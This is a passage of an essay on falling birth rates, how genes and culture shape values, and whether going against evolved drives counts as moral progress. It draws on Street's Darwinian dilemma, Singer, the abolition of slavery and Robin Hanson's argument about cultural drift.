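Within such groups, the number of children a couple has may be only weakly related to the size of the families they grew up in. Murphy cites a study of Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, in which the correlation between a couple's number of children and the number in either spouse's family of birth was below 0.1. Among Hutterites, the correlation with parents' family size was higher, at 0.31 for sons and 0.23 for daughters. The Amish correlations may be low because parents pass on the wish for a large family so thoroughly that nearly everyone has it, leaving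 differences that are mostly due to luck and health. The effect on the wider population depends on whether Amish children stay Amish and go on having more children than their neighbours.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 belong to a closed group whose women have six children each, 85% of whom stay. Women outside the group, including those who leave it, have 1.6 children each. After five generations the group has grown from 10 people to about 1,080, while the rest of the population has shrunk from 990 to about 600. If the number of children per woman in the group instead falls by one each generation, the group reaches only about 117 people before it starts to shrink.

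The first outcome needs no special genes. Teaching is enough if the group keeps both its children and its habits, so closed groups are the most likely route to a recovery. But living apart from neighbours gets much harder as a group grows. It may run short of farmland, and members who take jobs in town will meet the people and ideas that the group has kept at a distance. However, the members who leave may mostly be those least suited to the group's life, in which case those who stay will be harder to tempt away. Nobody yet knows whether this effect would outweigh the greater contact with outsiders.

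### Whether people are losing the ability to have children

Some biologists expect weaker selection for fertility to push birth rates further down. Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, calls this danger a "post-transition trap". When couples had as many children as they could, those who conceived easily left more descendants than those who struggled. Today both groups may stop at two children, and clinics help those who struggle to conceive. Selection against mutations that make conception harder is therefore weaker, and these mutations can build up.

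Henneberg and Rühli argue in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) that the trap is no longer just a hypothesis and that it can affect people's ability to have children within a few generations. They expect more and more couples to need medical help.

Inherited infertility could become more common during the recovery that Collins and Page describe, since people might inherit both a stronger wish for children and a weaker ability to conceive them. The mechanism is sound, but it is doubtful that it works quickly, because harmful mutations usually take many generations to add up. Later childbearing, obesity or pollution could also raise infertility. To show that mutations were responsible, researchers would have to find that inherited causes of infertility have become more common among people of the same age. For now, differences in the ability to conceive probably explain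 little of the variation in birth rates. Murphy doubts that they explain much of the resemblance in family size between parents and children either, because the pattern is so similar for men and women.

### When genes follow culture

Adult milk drinking is the best-known case of a cultural change altering human genes. Young mammals digest the sugar in milk with an enzyme, lactase, which most stop making after weaning. Most people stop too, but in populations with a long history of herding, many adults carry a genetic variant that keeps them making lactase.

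In 2022 the chemist Richard Evershed and his colleagues compared traces of milk fat in prehistoric pots with DNA from ancient skeletons. Europeans had used milk since the beginning of farming, up to 9,000 years ago. The gene variant that lets adults digest milk first appears in skeletons from about 4700 BC but became common only around 1000 BC, some 120 generations later. This spread was unusually fast for a single gene. The researchers suggest that the variant helped most during famines and epidemics, when diarrhoea from undigested milk could kill people who were already weak.

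Selection on family size could work faster than this. The milk variant started out extremely rare, but the many variants that affect family size are already common, and small changes in how common each one is can noticeably shift the average within a few generations. However, the milk variant stayed useful for thousands of years because people went on keeping cattle, sheep and goats, and the conditions that favour genes for larger families may not last that long. The milk variant also helped people do what their culture had already taught them to do, whereas genes that restored large families would have to work against what most people have learned to want.

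In 2025 Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, argued that culture now adapts people to their surroundings faster than genes can. They divide the breeder's equation by the length of a generation:

change per year = heritability × selection differential ÷ generation time in years.

A genetic generation, the time from a parent's birth to a child's, lasts decades, while a cultural generation, the time between learning something and passing it on, can last seconds. Learners can also choose whom to copy, which may make the selection differential larger, and teachers can correct mistakes, which may make inheritance more exact. Suppose heritability is 0.2 and the selection differential is one child for both genes and culture. If people pass on their ideas about family size a year after learning them, culture can change the average in one year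 by as much as genes can in 30.

Waring and Wood conclude that culture increasingly solves problems before genes have time to respond. Their equation supports this claim about speed but is less informative about the direction of change. The selection differential depends on who has more children in the genetic version, but on whom people copy in the cultural version, and they may copy a childless judge. Waring and Wood note that early farming spread even though it made people less healthy, because farming states were powerful and well armed. Culture can therefore lower a population's fertility as quickly as it can raise it again.

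Because values can change this quickly, birth rates might recover for reasons unrelated to who leaves more descendants. If people came to admire parents of three as they now admire successful professionals, birth rates could rise within a decade, even among people whose genes and upbringing had prepared them for small families.

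## Whether rejecting an evolved drive is an improvement

If large families became common again, and later small ones did, neither change would show whether a woman who is glad to be childless was right. To judge whether she or the soldier did well to go against what natural selection favoured, we need a standard other than whether a value lasts.

### The case for rebellion

In 1893 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave a lecture at Oxford called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued against some of his contemporaries, who thought society should imitate nature and let the weak perish. Huxley said nature gives no moral guidance, since a thief follows it as closely as a philanthropist does. He thought a society makes moral progress by fighting the process that produced its members. He later compared society to a garden, which lasts only as long as a gardener keeps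 protecting its plants from weeds that would otherwise crowd them out.

Richard Dawkins gave the idea its modern form in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He described bodies as machines that genes build and that pass the genes on, but he thought people could defy their genes. He later gave contraception as an everyday example. He also coined the word "meme" for an idea or habit that spreads from one mind to another. A meme can spread without benefiting the people who hold it, so he hoped people would defy some memes too.

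The psychologist Keith Stanovich explained in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) why someone might want to reject an evolved drive. What is good for a person's genes is usually, but not always, good for the person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five men who fight their rivals dies before having children, that the survivors have three children each, and that peaceful men have two. Fighters average 2.4 children, so a taste for fighting spreads even though fighting kills a fifth of the men who have it. A man who notices this taste in himself need not endorse it. Stanovich thinks that quick, automatic responses mostly serve goals that genes built in, and that slower reflection lets people pursue their own goals. Like Dawkins, he wants people to examine the ideas they get from others as critically as their instincts.

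The philosopher Peter Singer was more interested in where reflection leads. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he started from the kinds of altruism that selection could have favoured, towards relatives, people who return favours and members of one's own group. People in a group have to justify themselves to each other. A hunter who wants a larger share won't persuade anyone by saying that it's for him, so he says that he did more of the work. He then has to accept that anyone else who does more work deserves more too. Once people are used to reasoning this way, someone will eventually ask why the same reasons shouldn't apply beyond the group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

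These writers think that people can reject what evolution gave them and that they sometimes ought to. Contraception is good evidence only for the first claim. Likewise, the Leningrad scientists proved that a person can starve beside food, but whether a seed collection was worth their lives is still an open question. Huxley's argument has a similar limit. If a drive isn't good just because it evolved, it isn't bad for that reason either. Parents' love for their children evolved, and perhaps hostility to strangers did too. Anyone who wants to keep only the love must be relying on some other value. Frankfurt's idea that people can side with one of their own desires does not supply that value, because a raider could endorse his hostility as sincerely as a mother endorses her love.

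### Street's dilemma

Some philosophers, known as moral realists, think the missing standard is moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If attacking strangers is wrong in this sense, a raider who gives up his hostility corrects a mistake. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argued that realism about values of any kind, moral or not, fits badly with what we know about evolution.

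Street starts from the premise that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everyone thinks they have a reason to help a family member and owe more to their own children than to strangers. Ancestors inclined to think this way would have left more descendants than others. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and if people had evolved to live as lions do, they would probably approve of different things. Careful thought doesn't free people from this influence, because they can only test a value against their other values, which selection also shaped.

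A realist then has to explain how selection's influence on our values is related to the truth about value. One answer is that they are unrelated. In that case, Street says, expecting our values to be true is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. If selection had in effect tossed a coin to answer each of ten separate yes-or-no questions about value, the chance of getting all ten right would be one in 1,024.

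The other answer is that selection favoured people who could see moral truths, just as it favoured people who could see cliffs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. We have to mention the cliff to explain why it helps to see one, but we can explain why people feel they should look after their children without mentioning any moral truth. Children survive better when their parents look after them, and this would be so even if parents had no real duty to do it. The realist must therefore accept either a huge coincidence between evolved values and moral truths or a poor scientific explanation.

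The argument does not show that any particular value is false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad, who are interested in which values developers should give AI systems, point out that an engineer who thought evolution had discredited all her values could hardly then build them into a machine.

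Street rejects realism but still thinks that things can be valuable, because she thinks their value depends on the attitudes of the people who value them. As Dale and Saad note, nobody worries that evolution has misled people about etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what good manners are. On Street's view, the raider improves only by standards that he already accepts or would reach by thinking his values through. If he still approves of raiding after that, he makes no mistake, however much his victims object. Many people find this hard to believe, which is one reason realists keep trying to answer Street's argument.

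They could first question how much selection explains. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, discusses the incest taboo, which many researchers think grew out of the sexual aversion between people raised together, as on the kibbutzim. But people feel the aversion towards those they grew up with, whereas the taboo is about siblings. A private distaste also doesn't explain why people condemn what others do. A drive and a moral rule can therefore favour the same behaviour without one having produced the other.

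Realists could also defend the idea that selection tracked moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. Cofnas describes a further possibility, in which early human groups made rules and punished people who broke them. If the rule-makers had discovered some moral truths by reasoning, people who took easily to those rules would have done better, and their descendants would have inherited that inclination. Cofnas doubts that this happened, and thinks we can explain people's morals without supposing that there are any moral truths.

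### Whether concern for everyone is an exception

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied to Street in 2012 by conceding most of her argument. They agree that evolution discredits many ordinary moral beliefs, but make an exception for a principle of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which they call universal benevolence. It holds that people have a reason to do what is best for all beings that can feel, counting everyone's good equally. Selection would hardly have favoured this. Under the principle, a mother who can save either her own child or two strangers' children should save the two, but by Hamilton's count she would lose one child and gain nothing. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people reached the principle by reasoning. The ability to reason spread because it was useful, and people then used it to discover things that didn't help them survive, as in higher mathematics.

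Selection working against a belief can't be enough to justify it. The Shakers' belief that sex is the root of evil lowers fitness even more reliably than universal benevolence does. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore also require that a principle seem self-evident after careful reflection, and that other careful thinkers reach it independently. Shaker doctrine would presumably fail these tests, and universal benevolence might too, since plenty of careful thinkers believe that a mother should save her own child first.

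They also require that nothing else unconnected with truth could plausibly explain the belief, but culture might explain it. Suppose societies in which people treated fellow citizens fairly, whoever their parents were, traded more and fought better than societies of feuding families. The fairer societies would have spread, and their teachers would have praised impartiality in general terms. Some listeners would then have taken this literally and applied impartiality to foreigners and animals.

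This story describes only what could have happened, but Cofnas argues that the same is true of every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief, including Street's. If such stories don't discredit beliefs, Street's argument fails, and so does the case that de Lazari-Radek and Singer make against ordinary morality. If they do, a single plausible story about universal benevolence is enough to discredit it too. Cofnas thinks they do, and offers one about benevolence. A single untested story seems a weak reason to abandon a belief, but Cofnas is right that benevolence and partiality should be judged by the same standard. Even if genes could not have produced impartial concern, it need not have come from reason, because other things also change people's minds.

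### Why values change

People sometimes change a value because they hear a good reason to. They may also change it because their circumstances have changed, such as when they become richer or safer. They may copy people with prestige, or give in to people with power. A value can also spread without anyone changing their mind, if societies that hold it conquer or outlast those that don't. Only a good reason directly supports the new value, though the other causes might happen to lead people to a better one.

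People can be undiscriminating about whom they copy. In an experiment that Richerson and Boyd describe, quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, people gave their views on student activism after hearing an expert's opinion. They were as likely to adopt the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as that of an expert on activism. Reasoning can also start a change even if most people never follow the argument, because others may copy or obey the few it persuades.

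People can also easily see progress where there is none. According to *Whither Moral Progress?*, if they measure the past by its distance from their own views, even random change will look like steady improvement. Suppose a society has yes-or-no views on many questions and reverses a random tenth of them each generation. People will agree with 90% of their parents' generation's views, 82% of their grandparents', 66% of those from five generations ago and 55% of those from ten generations ago. Each generation will see history as progress toward its own views, although its descendants will hold different ones.

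In 2015 the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that attitudes to war, torture, slavery, colonialism and votes for women have all moved in a liberal direction over centuries and in nearly every country. He thought the best explanation was that people were gradually learning the moral truth.

The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year in *Testing Moral Progress* that wealth explains the trend better. Many of the values on Huemer's list tend to occur together. Richer nations hold them more strongly, nations adopt them as they get richer, and a sudden rise in wealth brings a sudden shift in values. Hanson also argued that rational learning should not produce a steady trend, because someone who can predict that he will be more opposed to torture next year should be more opposed to it already. That is true of ideal reasoners, but real people can take generations to accept a conclusion that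 costs them money, so a steady trend doesn't rule out learning.

*Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, compares the trend toward liberal values with the move to plainer clothes. Ornate dress stopped signalling rank once the middle class could afford it, so fashion changed in many places at once without anyone discovering that plain clothes are correct. Cofnas adds that liberal values are in many people's interest, and that people in safe, prosperous societies find it easier to empathise with others. If so, the trend isn't random, but it still isn't evidence of moral truth.

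### The abolition of slavery

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) lists the abolition of slavery as a good candidate for moral progress and quotes the historian Seymour Drescher, who called slavery "the perennial institution". In Britain, a national campaign against the slave trade began in 1787. About 400,000 people signed petitions in 1792, Parliament banned the British trade in 1807, and an 1833 act ended slavery in most of the empire.

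Arguments clearly played a part. Most of the petitioners owned no slaves and had little to gain from abolition, and the government later paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. But the bishop Gregory of Nyssa had already condemned slavery in the fourth century, and it continued for another 1,400 years. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* makes a similar point about animals. The Indian emperor Ashoka objected to slaughtering them in the third century BC, but people now farm them on a far larger scale.

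The same essay suggests that abolition owed more to economics than to morality. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies were in decline. Drescher answered that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, and planters in Cuba, Brazil and the American South went on making money from slavery for decades. Wealth alone does not explain the timing either, since the Dutch were about as rich as the British but had hardly any popular movement against slavery and kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

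Power explains much of how abolition spread. British warships stopped slave ships in the Atlantic and in 1850 entered Brazilian harbours to seize them, after which Brazil ended its own slave trade. In the United States, the Union army's victory in the Civil War ended slavery. France abolished slavery in 1794, after slaves in its colony of Saint-Domingue had revolted, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. These cases fit Cofnas's view that a society's norms depend largely on the balance of power between its factions.

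Selection among groups explains the least about why societies gave up slavery. Societies with slaves had competed successfully for thousands of years, and most of those that gave up slavery did not die out but changed their laws within a few decades. The defeat of the Confederacy is the closest example of such selection.

Whether abolition would have happened anyway is disputed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argued that it was contingent, because a lasting movement to ban slavery arose only once. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several to have arisen independently. He attributes their rarity to the profits of slavery and to slaveholders' violence against opponents.

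That an abolition movement arose independently only once is weaker evidence for Brown than it looks, because the British movement spread so widely that nobody had the chance to start another from nothing. Those who think abolition was likely can also argue that it needed conditions ancient Rome lacked, such as cheap printing and a large commercial middle class. The Dutch and French cases are better evidence for Brown, since the Dutch had both of those conditions and France re-enslaved people within a decade of freeing them.

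If Brown is right, Huemer's view that societies converge on moral truth of their own accord is harder to believe. Abolition could still be an improvement, since people can arrive at a better view by luck. The best reason for calling it an improvement doesn't depend on how it came about. Enslaved people fled and revolted wherever they could, and no slaveholder would have accepted the same treatment for himself. Singer's hunter has to give this kind of reason, one that holds no matter who gives it.

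Abolition was a fairly modest rejection of evolved drives, because the petitioners had no plantations to give up. Most planters, who had a great deal to lose, resisted until Parliament agreed to compensate them.

### When moral concern widens

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that the standard evolutionary account of morality is a poor guide to how much people can come to care about outsiders. According to that account, morality helped members of a group to cooperate, partly so that they could compete with other groups. Some conservatives infer that people will never care much about outsiders, but Buchanan and Powell point out that the account cannot explain the concern for outsiders that many people already have.

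They propose that people's moral responses vary with their surroundings. For ancestral groups, strangers could bring disease, raid the camp or compete for scarce food, and hostility to them may often have helped people survive. People who are safe and well fed, and who can trade and cooperate with outsiders, can extend moral concern to them with less risk. That concern shrinks if the dangers return, or if enough people believe they have. A politician who convinces voters that foreigners carry disease can revive the old hostility even if the foreigners are healthy.

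The British campaign against the slave trade partly fits this account. It stalled in the 1790s, when war with France and the revolt in Saint-Domingue alarmed Parliament, but it succeeded in 1807 while Britain was still at war. The Dutch case suggests that security and wealth may make wider concern possible, but that people still have to argue and organise for it.

Buchanan and Powell think that moral progress can come from rightly ceasing to condemn something harmless, as well as from including more people. A Shaker who left the village, married and lost his guilt about sex may have improved by accepting an evolved drive. His case helps correct Huxley, who made progress sound like a permanent fight against human nature.

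The philosopher Hanno Sauer is more optimistic. In *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), he argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the conservatives, and in *Moral Teleology* he maintains that some social mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement. A commentator took a related view in July 2026, responding to Singh's theory of culture, in which people keep whatever traditions seem useful to them. The commentator argued that cruel punishment has declined and moral concern has widened, contrary to what the theory would predict, and credited empathy, reflection and institutions. Hanson's earlier work on wealth gives a reason for doubt, because institutions and empathy may themselves depend on prosperity.

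### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson now thinks that modern values are mostly drifting. In *Our Big Oops*, online by February 2025, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if its speed, the bends and the delay in steering remain within certain limits. Similarly, a culture stays well adapted only if there are enough different cultures, and selection among them is strong enough, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and their own norms.

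By his account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were slow to change. A culture that adopted harmful norms was weakened by war, famine or disease, and its neighbours took over. Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures rarely die now, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Differences in birth rates still select among cultures, but this takes centuries.

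Hanson thinks only some of culture is drifting. A firm can try a new way of managing its stock, and rivals will copy it if it works, but a couple cannot so easily try a new form of marriage that everyone they know condemns. Norms that depend on conformity therefore get little testing, and he expects them either to change at random or to move back towards the habits of foragers. He suspects that the modern taste for travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and the declines in war, religion, self-control and fertility, are partly a return to those habits.

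In June 2026, Hanson tried to quantify the problem in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*. He asked five chatbots how much faster societies would correct the causes of low fertility if selection among cultures were as strong as it used to be. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take about 275. This is hardly evidence, because chatbots' answers tend to follow the premise of the question. When a reader asked a chatbot how much faster culture corrects itself today, the answer was that changes in what people admire happen 5 to 20 times as fast as before.

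If Hanson is right about drift, endorsement is much less reassuring. The woman who is glad to be childless may have thought about where her wish came from and still approve of it. But people learn from others what to want as well as how to get it, so the standards she judges her wish by may have drifted along with it. People in a culture that has gone wrong would, on reflection, approve of its values just as warmly. Hanson applies this to himself in a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, where he writes that he loves his culture deeply but no longer trusts it.

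### Whether drift is bad

The older values are open to the same doubt. Selection among peasant cultures favoured norms that helped a village survive wars and famines, and Street's dilemma applies to those norms as much as to instincts. Foot-binding, for example, survived centuries of war and famine. If people's approval of their own values is no evidence that those values are good when their culture has drifted, it is no evidence when their culture is well adapted either. The abolitionists were also activists who campaigned for reasons unrelated to survival, so their success might count as drift by Hanson's description, but hardly anyone would want to reverse it on that ground.

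Drift is also probably the wrong word for the change Hanson worries about most. If small families spread because people copied educated professionals, as Richerson and Boyd think, the change had a direction and a cause. Some of Hanson's readers make this objection, arguing that selection among ideas is stronger than ever and now favours ideas that spread quickly over ideas that help their holders have children.

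The most basic objection is that Hanson has to make a value judgement of his own to call cultural drift a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the question of whose point of view makes it one. If the Amish eventually replace liberal societies, selection among cultures will have worked as it should. Hanson objects that the world would then be less liberal and less inventive, but his own culture taught him to care about those things. A reply that appears to be his accepts this. It argues that people have reason to protect what they value in their culture if a very different one would replace it, just as Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall. He invites people to look at their culture from outside only so that they will see the threat.

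This makes Hanson's argument more modest and more convincing. It becomes a warning to people with maladaptive values that they may not be able to pass them on, and it no longer implies that those values are mistaken. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson says that anyone who wants to achieve something through their long-term lineage needs that lineage to survive. But people can also care about things that don't depend on their lineage. If a childless doctor wants to cure her patients and does, she has achieved her goal regardless of who lives in her city centuries later.

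Even for people who want their values to last, it is unclear what they should do. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which draws on an interview with Hanson and largely shares his worry, suspects that his reasoning is circular, because he wants to protect parts of modern culture from natural selection but blames the problem on culture having escaped it. One of the things he most wants to save is the search for truth. The paper doubts that this requires bringing back strong selection among cultures, and suggests that monasteries have preserved such things before. It considers the weakest part of his argument to be the forecast that innovation will stop as the population falls, because past innovation depended on much besides the number of people.

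Some critics would welcome weaker selection, because competition between groups may favour people who care more about their own side and less about everyone else. If so, anyone who accepts universal benevolence, or merely dislikes war, could hope that such competition never becomes as strong as it once was, even if this puts their own culture's survival at some risk.

Hanson himself weighs adaptation against other values. He writes in *Our Big Oops* that a great revival of poverty, war and disease might help restore selection among cultures, but that the harm would obviously be severe. He counts the resulting suffering and early death against this remedy, even though it might make cultures fitter.
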